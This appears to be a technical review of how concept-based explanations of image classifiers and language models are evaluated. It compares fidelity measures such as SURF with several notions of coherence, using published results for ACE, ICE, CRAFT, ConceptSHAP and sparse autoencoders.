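# Fidelity and Coherence as Criteria for Judging Concept Explanations of Neural Networks

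## Concept explanations, their examples, and the two questions asked of them

A concept explanation describes what a trained neural network does in terms of a few patterns that a person can recognise. Researchers developed the idea mainly for image classifiers, which score a photograph for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". The class with the highest score is the network's prediction. The network computes these scores using millions of numbers fixed during training, and a person can't learn why a photograph scored high for "police van" by reading those numbers one by one. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied their method, ACE, to a widely used classifier and found that the van's tyre and the police logo were among the most important concepts for that class. They illustrated each concept with a handful of image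 fragments. Explanations of this kind are post-hoc, meaning that someone makes them after training, without changing the network.

A heat map, an older way to explain a classifier, marks the pixels that most affected a score but leaves the viewer to guess what about them mattered. *CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, gives a clear example of how a concept explanation differs. ResNet50, a standard classifier, labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The concept explanation attaches two concepts to regions of the photograph: dirt, which is common in the training photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people tend to wear when they clear snow. These concepts suggest a hypothesis about the mistake that someone could test.

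We can ask two questions about any concept explanation. The first is how closely it reproduces the network's outputs, which is its fidelity. The second is whether the example pictures for each concept belong together, so that a reader can tell what the concept is. This is called coherence, though different research groups use that word for quite different measurements.

### From activations to concepts

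Methods of this family split the network in two at an inner layer. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) call the two parts the extractor E and the classifier C. E turns an image I into activations, the numbers the chosen layer produces for that image, and C turns the activations into class scores. The whole network is therefore F(I) = C(E(I)).

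In the image networks at issue, the activations form a grid. ResNet50's last grid has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each, and each position corresponds roughly to a region of the photograph. Take the grids for many images, stack all the positions on top of one another, and the result is a large table V with one row per position. A reducer is a procedure that compresses this table:

V = SP + U

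Each row of P is a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. S holds the concept scores, which measure how much of each concept is present at each position. U is the remainder, the part of the activations that the concepts don't capture. The reducer chooses S and P to minimise the sum of the squared entries of U. For example, the activations at a position over a dog's ear might be 3.1 times one concept vector plus 0.4 times another, plus a remainder. Zhang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts. With ten concepts, the reducer turns the 2,048 numbers at each position into ten scores.

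The common reducers differ in what they allow S and P to be. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write them all as the same minimisation under different constraints:

- k-means clustering sorts the rows of V into groups and represents each row by the centre of its group. Every row therefore has exactly one concept, and mixtures are impossible.
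- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, beginning with the one along which the activations vary most. For a given number of concepts it leaves the smallest remainder, but its scores can be negative, and it can miss a pattern that is present in every image of a class, since such a pattern does not vary.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of S and P to be zero or more. It can only build an activation by adding parts together, which tends to give concepts that look like parts of objects.
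- An autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to compress the activations and rebuild them. A variational autoencoder compresses each activation to a range of likely scores instead of a single point, and its rebuilding step need not be a simple product like SP. A sparse autoencoder, the usual choice for language models, has more concepts than the activations have dimensions but lets only a few be active at once. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give its usual training objective as the squared remainder plus a penalty for using many concepts.

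Each concept in the list also needs an importance, a measure of how much it matters for "police van". The usual approach shifts the activations slightly along the concept vector and measures how the class score changes. Zhang and colleagues average that change over many activations. ACE uses the TCAV score, the fraction of a class's images for which the shift raises the class score. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, from sensitivity analysis, which measure how much of the variation in an output comes from varying one concept.

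There is one case in which the arithmetic becomes exact. If C does nothing but average the activations over the grid, multiply by a set of weights W and add a constant b, then substituting SP + U for the activations gives

class score = average(S) · PW + average(U) · W + b

The importances are the entries of PW and are the same for every image. Zhang and colleagues chose the last layer for this reason. At earlier layers, the response to a small change varies between images, so an average importance is only an estimate. The middle term is the contribution of the remainder. An explanation that mentions only the concepts omits this term, so its class score is off by exactly that amount.

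### The pictures

A reader can't interpret a row of 2,048 numbers, so the explanation has to show examples, which are the concept's prototypes. Zhang and colleagues average each concept's score over the grid of every training image and take the images with the highest averages. They then lay the grid of scores over the photograph, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and highlight only the regions above 0.5. People in their experiments saw five such pictures per concept. CRAFT cuts the images into crops beforehand and shows the highest-scoring ones. ACE divides each image into segments, clusters the segments by their activations, and discards those far from the rest of their cluster.

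People name the concepts after the procedure has run. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT produced only vectors, scores and six sets of image crops, which Fel, Picard and colleagues interpreted as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If the crops for a concept have nothing visible in common, a reader either cannot name it or, perhaps worse, names it after something that two or three of them happen to share.

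### Different tests for different objects

Fidelity can be computed without displaying any images, but it requires a surrogate, which produces an output from the explanation. In the surrogate that Zhang and colleagues use, E turns an image into activations, and the reducer turns those into concept scores. Multiplying the scores by the concept vectors gives rebuilt activations, which C turns into class scores. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe such a measure as a choice of surrogate and a choice of how to compare its outputs with the network's. Zhang and colleagues use two comparisons. The first is the share of images on which the surrogate and the network agree about the label. The second is the relative error, which is the total absolute difference between the two sets of scores divided by the total size of the network's scores.

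Ghorbani and colleagues introduced coherence as the requirement that examples of a concept look like each other and unlike the examples of other concepts. They tested this by showing 30 people sets of six images and asking which one did not belong, a task that did not require knowing what the network predicted. Participants identified the odd image 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts.

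The two tests therefore apply to different objects. Replacing every prototype with a random photograph would leave the fidelity score unchanged, because the surrogate doesn't use prototypes. Scrambling only the weights in C would change the importances, but each concept would keep its prototypes, and people would judge them just as alike as before. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that detects "a sun or a dog". A single concept covering both could be enough to get the classifier's outputs right, but the reader would see a mix of suns and dogs. Nauta and Seifert meant this as a warning against judging explanations by their brevity, but it works equally well as a warning about fidelity.

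### Faithful, plausible, coherent, stable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a more general form of this distinction for language processing. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible explanation convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce sentences that people like, but these may not match the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a program's forecast of reoffending and trusts the explanation. They argue that human judgement measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness.

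Fidelity is one such test. It relies on the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Taken literally, this is too strong, because two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result. A surrogate that fails to reproduce the model's outputs is therefore good evidence against an explanation, but one that reproduces them is weaker evidence for it. Jacovi and Goldberg also call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, since any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere.

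Coherence is not quite the same as plausibility. For the class "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Pictures of jerseys belong together, but a reader might find jerseys a strange reason to predict basketball, at least until learning that they appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs the researchers inspected.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Co-12, an influential list of twelve properties of a good explanation, and used it to sort the evaluation methods in 361 papers. In the Co-12, "coherence" means agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs. Faithfulness appears as "correctness", and fidelity falls under "completeness". The likeness of a concept's examples, which intruder tests measure, falls under "covariate complexity" rather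 than "coherence". Covariate complexity covers how hard an explanation's building blocks are to understand.

*TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) takes a further sense of coherence from signal processing. It treats the network's outputs over a set of images as one signal and the surrogate's outputs as another, splits both into frequencies, and computes how linearly related they are at each frequency, on a scale from 0 to 1.

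| Sense of "coherence" | What the measure compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Example coherence | The prototypes of one concept with each other, and with those of other concepts | Ghorbani and colleagues |
| Spectral coherence | The network's outputs with the surrogate's outputs | Akpudo and colleagues |
| Agreement with prior knowledge | The explanation with what its reader already believes | Nauta and colleagues |

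From here on, "example coherence" and "spectral coherence" keep their full names wherever confusion is possible.

Stability is another separate property. A reducer is stable if it finds the same concepts when run again. Song and colleagues call this "consistency". In the Co-12, "consistency" mainly means that identical inputs get identical explanations, and *Coherentice* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses "concept consistency" when introducing its coherence measure, so the word alone does not show which property is meant.

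Stability varies widely. Fel, Boutin and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the same images and measured the mismatch between them. On ResNet50, it was 0.08 for k-means, 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for PCA. For language models, Paulo and Belrose trained large sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point, and in one case just 30% of the concepts reappeared (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports figures of about 64% and 56% for two sparsity settings and close to zero for a third.

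Stability may well accompany the other virtues. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable concepts carry most of the information that matters for reconstructing activations and for prediction. But stability doesn't settle either of the two questions. PCA, for example, has no random starting point, so it returns the same directions every time on the same data, whatever their prototypes look like.

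There are three views of how fidelity and example coherence relate, or should relate. Kumar and Ahuja put fidelity first. For them, an explanation fails if no simple calculation leads from its concepts to the network's outputs, however compelling its pictures are. Zhang and colleagues treat fidelity and intelligibility to people as separate requirements, and expect that increasing one can reduce the other. Akpudo and colleagues count coherence as part of faithfulness and average it with fidelity into a single score, although they compute spectral coherence rather than example coherence.

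## The case for putting fidelity first

The case for putting fidelity first is that an explanation is a claim about how the network behaves. Concepts can describe the photographs well without supporting that claim. Coherent examples may even make this harder to notice, because a reader who sees six matching image crops has little reason to suspect that the explanation leaves anything out.

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) compared their method of the same name with CRAFT on ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They designed FACE to preserve the network's predictions. For the class "rabbit", CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked body fur first. For "grey hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. Most people would find CRAFT's explanations more natural, but Bhusal and colleagues argue that human expectations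 are a poor guide because a network uses whatever reduces its training error. The examples show that two explanations of one network can both look sensible and still differ on what matters most, though the pictures alone don't show which ranking is right.

Experiments on language models provide harder evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports on sparse autoencoders applied to transformers (the networks behind language models) with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, yet the concepts could get interpretability scores close to those from a trained network. (To score a concept, a language model describes it from examples, then uses the description to predict where else it is active.) Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but fixed part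 of the autoencoder at random values. Interpretability was 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The partly random autoencoders also matched the trained ones at causal editing, in which a researcher changes the network's behaviour by altering a concept (0.73 against 0.72). So readable concepts are weak evidence that an explanation has found something the network learned, and so are some tests of influence on the output.

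### Label agreement and relative error

The two comparisons that Zhang and colleagues use have simple formulas. Write F(i) for the network's output on image i and F̂(i) for the surrogate's output. Then

label agreement = (number of images where F and F̂ choose the same label) ÷ (number of images)

relative error = (sum of |F(i) − F̂(i)|) ÷ (sum of |F(i)|)

where the outputs in the second formula are scores for a single class.

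Suppose the network labels four photographs zebra, horse, zebra and dog, and the surrogate labels them zebra, horse, horse and dog. They agree on three of the four, so label agreement is 75%. Suppose also that the network's scores for the correct class are 10, 8, 12 and 10, while the surrogate's are 9, 8, 9 and 12. The absolute differences add up to 6 and the network's scores add up to 40, so the relative error is 6/40, or 0.15.

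The two measures can disagree. A surrogate that halved every class score would never change the top class, so its label agreement would be 100% despite a relative error of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also left most of the network's 1,000 classes out of both measures. They counted only the top five classes as candidates for label agreement and computed relative error only for the correct class.

### The surrogate behind every figure

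Both formulas contain F̂, but an explanation provides only concepts, pictures and importances, so someone has to decide how to turn these into a class score. They could rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network, as Zhang and colleagues do. They could also train a new network to get from the concept scores to the output, or multiply each concept score by its importance and add up the results. The same explanation can get a different fidelity with each method.

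Kumar and Ahuja build this dependence into their definition of faithfulness. They write φ for the network, E for the explanation, s for the surrogate and d for a measure of the difference between two outputs:

Faith(E; d, s) = ∫ d(φ(X), s(E(X))) dX

For each input X, the surrogate s turns the explanation E(X) into an output, d measures how far that output is from the network's, and the integral adds up the differences over all inputs. An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the network's output for every input. Since nobody can test every input, the integral becomes an average over test images in practice. Under this definition, a fidelity figure means little unless the paper reporting it specifies s and d.

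These choices matter even with a good reducer. Bhusal and colleagues show why concepts can rebuild the activations almost perfectly and still change the predictions. Let δ be the small difference between the rebuilt activations and the original ones. The last layer multiplies activations by its weights W, so the class scores change by Wδ. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If δ points in a direction where the weights are large, a small δ can change the probabilities a lot. Reducers find the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that separate a train from a bus.

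Their experiment used images that ResNet-34 classified correctly. When they rebuilt the activations from CRAFT's concepts, the network labeled only 40% of the "train" images correctly. For "English springer", a breed of dog, every method preserved the label, but the probabilities shifted considerably under CRAFT and under ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues.

FACE adds a penalty to the reducer's usual objective:

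½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(network's probabilities ‖ surrogate's probabilities)

Here A holds the activations and UWᵀ the rebuilt ones (W is now the table of concept vectors, not the last layer's weights). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ICE had a reconstruction error of 0.296 and a divergence of 0.359. FACE rebuilt the activations less accurately, with an error of 0.497, but matched the predictions better, with a divergence of 0.220.

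The penalty also loosely limits how far apart the two sets of probabilities can be. By Pinsker's inequality, their absolute differences add up to at most √(2 · KL). For a KL divergence of 0.220, this limit is 0.66, compared with a largest possible total of 2.

### Deletion tests

A popular alternative to comparing outputs directly is the deletion test. In the version that Fel and colleagues describe, the tester sets the score of the most important concept to zero, rebuilds the activations and records the network's output, then repeats this for each concept in order of importance. If the importances are right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every concept at zero and puts them back. Bhusal and colleagues use these tests to argue that FACE is faithful. On their deletion scale, where higher is better, FACE scored 0.891 for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, compared with 0.752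 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE.

Fel and colleagues proved that, at the last layer, any importance method that ranks concepts by their actual contributions gets the best possible deletion and insertion scores. This limits what the tests can establish, because the scores depend only on the order of the concepts. Importances of 5, 3 and 1 would score the same as 500, 2 and 1, although a reader would draw very different conclusions from them.

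Kumar and Ahuja raise other objections to deletion tests, including that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. ACE's test paints the relevant pixels grey, CRAFT's sets a concept score to zero, and another method's test fills the removed region with invented background. None of these is sure to remove the whole concept while leaving other concepts intact. With NMF, the concept vectors aren't perpendicular, so subtracting "fur" may also subtract part of "ears".

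Kumar and Ahuja also object that deletion creates inputs or activations unlike any in the network's training. A highly non-linear network can behave erratically on them, so a drop in accuracy may reflect the damage to the input more than the importance of the missing concept. They cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on such unnatural inputs to hide the features it used on natural ones. This is a serious problem for tests that grey out pixels and rerun the whole network. The objection is weaker at the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum and zeroing a concept removes only its term. Kumar and Ahuja left deletion tests out of their experiments, so this part of their case rests on argument and on earlier results about heat maps.

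### A surrogate a reader could follow

Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for measuring fidelity with a surrogate. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that calculation is a neural network, the reader still doesn't know how the concepts produce the output. The surrogate should also use everything the explanation contains, including the importances, since an error in a component it ignores can't affect the measured fidelity. Finally, the comparison with the original network should cover the scores for all classes, not just the winning or correct one.

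The surrogate in ICE's evaluation fails by these standards because it rebuilds thousands of activations, which no reader could do, and never uses the importances. ConceptSHAP looks for concepts from which a trained network can recover the correct labels. Its evaluation fails in the same ways and also has about a million learned parameters.

Their replacement, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), is a weighted sum:

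score for class i = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + α_K p_K

where p₁ to p_K are the image's scores on the K concepts for class i, and α₁ to α_K are their importances. For example, suppose "police van" has two concepts, a tyre with importance 3 and a logo with importance 4. An image that scores 2 for tyre and 1 for logo gets 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. There is nothing to train.

A weighted sum would approximate most parts of a network poorly, but the last layer is already a weighted sum. An explanation of this form can therefore match the layer perfectly if it gives each class one concept, the direction of that class's weight vector, and uses the vector's length as the importance. SURF's error for that explanation is zero, so if another explanation does badly, the linear form can't be the reason.

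SURF has two error measures. The score error is the average absolute difference between the network's class scores and the surrogate's, over all classes and images. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the differences add up to 0.4 and the probability error is 0.2, even though both predict the same label.

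The raw-score and probability measures each make up for a weakness in the other. Raw scores have no fixed scale, and averaging over a hundred classes dilutes an error on the top class. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but the softmax function gives most of the weight to the top class, so a surrogate could do well on this measure while getting all the other classes wrong.

### Randomising the explanation

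There is no independent record of how faithful an explanation is, so how can anyone test a measure of faithfulness? Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order they knew in advance. The first was the perfect explanation just described. For the second, they kept the perfect concept vectors but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1. For the third, they drew the vectors at random as well. They used a ResNet50 retrained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object classes, and averaged the results over ten runs. Kumar and Ahuja report the following figures, in which C-SHAP is the ConceptSHAP surrogate trained on the network's class probabilities:

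| Surrogate and measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF, score error | 0.00 | 2.70 | 3.17 |
| SURF, probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| SURF, label agreement | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| ICE, probability error | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ICE, label agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| C-SHAP, probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| C-SHAP, label agreement | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |

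ICE's fidelity measure gives a perfect score even to an explanation whose importances are random numbers, so a high score is no evidence that ICE's own importances are right. They may still be right, since ICE derives them from the network's weights. The result for ConceptSHAP is stranger, because its surrogate got nearly every label right for random concepts and most of them wrong for perfect ones.

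Label agreement can be high even when an explanation has poor fidelity, as the row for SURF's label agreement shows. With random importances, the surrogate still predicted the network's label 97.5% of the time, but its probabilities were almost as far off as those from a completely random explanation.

Some of that error probably comes from scale. The relative error on the correct class was 0.83, as we would expect if importances between 0 and 1 had shrunk the scores to about a sixth of their proper size. Small scores produce nearly equal probabilities across the 101 classes, whichever class scores highest. SURF counts this as a failure of the explanation, and in a sense it is, but a surrogate with the right ranking and the wrong scale has a different fault from one with meaningless concepts. The probability error is nearly the same for both (0.862 and 0.883). The score error distinguishes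 them slightly better, and label agreement does so easily.

### Seven methods under SURF

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods for finding concepts. CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by several directions instead of one. Each method found five concepts per class on the training images, and the test used separate images. The sparse autoencoder found 505 concepts shared by all 101 classes, with five active at a time. These are the results on the same ResNet50:

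| Method | Score error | Probability error | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

ICE shows how misleading label agreement can be. Its surrogate chose the network's label for 98.9% of images, but its probability error was 0.628. For example, the network might give "zebra" a probability of 0.90 while the surrogate gives it 0.27 and spreads the rest thinly over the other hundred classes. Both would choose "zebra" despite the large difference in probability.

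The comparison with the randomisation check is more damaging. CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP all had slightly higher score errors than a fully random explanation of this network, which had an error of 3.17. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP also had about the same probability error as the random explanation.

In CRAFT's defence, its Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the output each concept is responsible for. A concept with an index of 0.4 doesn't add 0.4 to the class score for each unit of the concept, so the indices shouldn't be read as weights in a sum. CRAFT's surrogate still agreed with the network's label on 90.6% of images, so its concepts evidently carry information about the prediction, and rescaling the importances might recover some of the lost fidelity. Kumar and Ahuja could answer that readers see the importances as CRAFT reports them and can't work out the network's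 output from those.

They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, including the sparse autoencoder. They don't say how low the error would have to be for a method to count as faithful. Whether 0.195 is too high surely depends on the use. The size of the error is easier to judge in their age-estimation task, where the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and the network itself was off by 5.14 years. CDISCO's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 32.6 years.

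The ranking of methods also depends on the network and the measure. In Kumar and Ahuja's further tests on VGG11, an older image classifier, the sparse autoencoder had the lowest score error (0.47) and the lowest probability error (0.567), but its label agreement was only 62.4%, compared with 93.7% for ICE. A user who cares only about labels would prefer ICE there, while one who cares about confidence would have no good option, because even the lowest probability error was high.

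### Why the methods fail

Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes. Most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. SURF uses the scores of all classes on every image, so the surrogate has to compute the zebra score of a piano photograph from zebra concepts. The reducer was fitted only to zebra images, so it reconstructs the piano's activations badly. The sparse autoencoder is trained on all the classes together, which may be why it did best. But ConceptSHAP also shares its concepts between classes and did about as badly as random, so sharing concepts isn't enough on its own.

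The other cause is that most methods don't require their concepts to account for the class scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for them fully only by including the remainder. The remainder, which SURF leaves out, has no prototypes or name, so it can't appear in the explanation a person sees.

Adding concepts improves fidelity under older measures, but not consistently under SURF. Zhang and colleagues, using an older measure, found that fidelity rose as they went from 5 concepts to 50. With SURF, Kumar and Ahuja found that CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP improved only marginally or got worse on at least one of the two errors, while the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the point where the curve levels off is a sensible number of concepts, since people can hold only a few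 items in mind and earlier researchers had chosen 10 or 25 more or less arbitrarily. HU-MCD did better than MCD with few concepts and worse with more, although a deletion test in the original HU-MCD work had favoured HU-MCD.

### How ICE and CRAFT can also score above 94%

On ResNet50, Akpudo and colleagues give ICE (with NMF) and CRAFT fidelities between 94.3% and 98.8%. Both sets of results can be correct, because they come from different tests. Akpudo and colleagues fitted a separate explanation to each class and evaluated it on that class, with 32 concepts instead of five. Their surrogate rebuilds the activations and runs the classifier on them, so the importances play no part. (The fidelity formula they print is the relative error, for which zero is perfect. The percentages in their tables are presumably one minus that error.)

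For ICE, the difference probably comes from the classes tested, since zebra concepts can reproduce the zebra score on zebras quite well and still give poor zebra scores for images of other classes. The simpler surrogate probably isn't the cause, because when ICE's importances are the entries of PW, multiplying them by the concept scores gives the same class score as rebuilding the activations and applying the last layer. The number of concepts doesn't look like the main reason either, because ICE gained little from extra concepts under SURF. For CRAFT, the surrogate matters too, because SURF uses its importances as weights and the other test ignores them.

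So a fidelity of 95% from the first kind of test is evidence that a class's concepts preserve most of what the network uses to score that class on its own images. It doesn't show that a reader could use the concepts and their importances to work out why the network preferred "zebra" to "horse".

### Limits of fidelity and of SURF

SURF applies only to the last layer, because at earlier layers a weighted sum would be wrong even for a perfect explanation. Kumar and Ahuja leave those layers to future work. Their main benchmark also fixes the number of concepts at five per output.

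Any measure of agreement with a network has another limit. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict numbers and found that a surrogate can match a network closely while missing what makes the network better than a simple model. Suppose a network predicts house prices mostly from floor area, as a straight line could, and gains some accuracy from a subtle effect of location. A surrogate that captures only floor area will agree with the network on most of the variation in price, so its fidelity will be high even though it omits the location effect that makes the network more accurate than a straight line. In several of Eshbaugh's cases, surrogates with high fidelity predicted the real data less well than linear models trained directly on it.

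Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap for reconstruction. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. Three of the four designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Although they tested how well autoencoders rebuild activations rather than a network's outputs, the result supports the same caution that a close match can come from the wrong features.

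SURF also doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja say so and ask researchers to report an interpretability analysis alongside it. *FaCT* (2025), which also puts great weight on faithfulness, concedes that a faithful concept explanation doesn't guarantee interpretable concepts. For example, the perfect explanation in the randomisation check has one concept for "police van", which is the network's own weight vector for that class. The concept's prototypes would presumably be pictures of police vans. The explanation's SURF error is zero, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about which features of a van the network uses.

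## The case for two separate requirements, traded against each other

Some researchers conclude from cases like the single police-van concept that fidelity is only one of two things an explanation needs. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) distinguish, for language models, between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model, and readability, which is how well a person can understand it. On this view researchers have to measure both, because a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other.

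Zhang and colleagues treated fidelity and coherence as separate requirements and also expected a trade-off, in which making concepts easier to understand can reduce fidelity. The claim of a trade-off needs its own evidence. Both ideas developed in the work on ACE, ConceptSHAP and ICE between 2019 and 2021.

### ACE and the demand for coherent examples

Ghorbani and colleagues proposed three requirements for concepts as a starting point, without claiming that the list was complete. A concept is meaningful if a single example of it means something on its own, as a patch of striped fur does and a single pixel doesn't, and if different people give it similar meanings. It is coherent if its examples look like each other and unlike those of other concepts. It is important if the network needs it to predict the class correctly.

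Their algorithm handles one class at a time:

1. Take 50 photographs of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pool contains textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize every segment to the network's input size and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 groups with k-means, and keep only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group.
4. Discard groups that come from very few photographs or have very few members.
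5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining group.

Steps 3 and 4 produce coherence by discarding segments. They are unlikely to keep a patch of grass that appears in one police-van photograph, but they will keep asphalt, which appears in nearly all of the photographs. Step 3 also assumes that segments with similar activations look alike to people, and Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that this does not always hold.

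In the odd-one-out test, each participant answered four practice questions, plus 15 on ACE's concepts and 15 on hand-labelled ones. Guessing would give about 17% correct, so ACE's 99% is good evidence that its examples belong together. Scores this high also make the test a poor way to rank methods, because any reasonable method would come close to the maximum.

In a second, harder experiment, participants first chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People evidently agreed more readily that the segments belonged together than on what they had in common.

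ACE produced some incoherent concepts, but none ranked among the five most important for any of the 100 classes. The concepts that matter to the network therefore seem to be ones that make sense to people, though the method may account for part of this agreement. TCAV derives a concept's direction from its examples, so a jumble of examples probably gives a vague direction and a low score.

The three requirements do not include fidelity. Importance comes closest, but every concept on a list can be important while the list as a whole leaves out most of what the network uses. ACE also provides no way to recover a class score from its concepts. Zhang and colleagues point out that it loses the information in the segments it discards and in the distance between each kept segment and the centre of its group, and that it cannot measure this loss. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023)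 adds that ACE cuts up the photographs without using the network, so the segments need not be meaningful units for the network.

### ConceptSHAP and the weight between the two aims

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, supplied a measure for the whole list of concepts, which they called completeness:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

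To find the accuracy in the first bracket, they train a small network to turn concept scores back into activations, then run the rest of the original network on those activations. Suppose the original network classifies 90% of images from 50 classes correctly, where guessing would get 2%. If accuracy using only the concept scores is 81%, completeness is (81 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 79/88, or about 0.90.

They illustrate the need for such a measure with a network that reports whether an odd number of features is present. Each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows the state of every feature except one can still predict the network's output no better than chance. A list that omits one feature therefore has a completeness of zero, however many important concepts it contains.

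ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that maximise a sum of three terms:

log-probability of the correct label
+ λ₁ × average similarity between each concept and its nearest image patches
− λ₂ × average similarity between different concepts

The top line rewards completeness. The other two correspond to the two halves of Ghorbani and colleagues' definition of coherence, since they reward examples that resemble each other and concepts that differ. (Both similarities are computed from activations, so people's judgement doesn't enter into them.)

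The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much a gain in one aim counts against a loss in the other. Suppose the average similarity of a concept's patches rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If λ₁ is 0.1, this adds 0.04 to the objective, about as much as raising the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.94. If λ₁ is 10, it adds 4, about as much as raising that probability from 0.02 to 1. Yeh and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.1 for artificial images and film reviews, and to 10 for photographs of animals, where the deeper network made the optimisation harder.

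They advise choosing the largest weights that still keep completeness high, usually above 0.95. This sets a minimum for fidelity and makes the concepts as coherent as possible within that limit. Larger weights reduced fidelity only a little in their experiments. On the animal photographs, completeness stayed above 0.9 for weights anywhere between 2 and 20. But they didn't show people the concepts found at different weights, so we don't know how much the larger weights improved readability. When they removed the completeness term altogether, leaving only coherence to optimize, completeness fell well below that of the full method.

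Twenty graduate students took part in a study using the artificial images, eight for each method. The images contained up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. For each concept, the students looked at the ten nearest patches and picked the shape the patches had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes from ConceptSHAP's concepts, compared with an average of 3.9 from PCA's, 3.8 from k-means's and 3.0 from ACE's.

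The mistakes are more informative than the averages. ACE gave the same shape twice, k-means gave a shape that had nothing to do with the labels, and one of PCA's concepts had two different shapes in all ten patches. Yeh and colleagues attribute the repeated and irrelevant shapes to a lack of completeness and the mixed concept to a lack of coherence. All three mistakes would confuse a reader, but the two causes need different remedies, and a single overall score would not show which one to apply.

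They also note that if completeness is very high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain. A researcher would need both scores to notice this.

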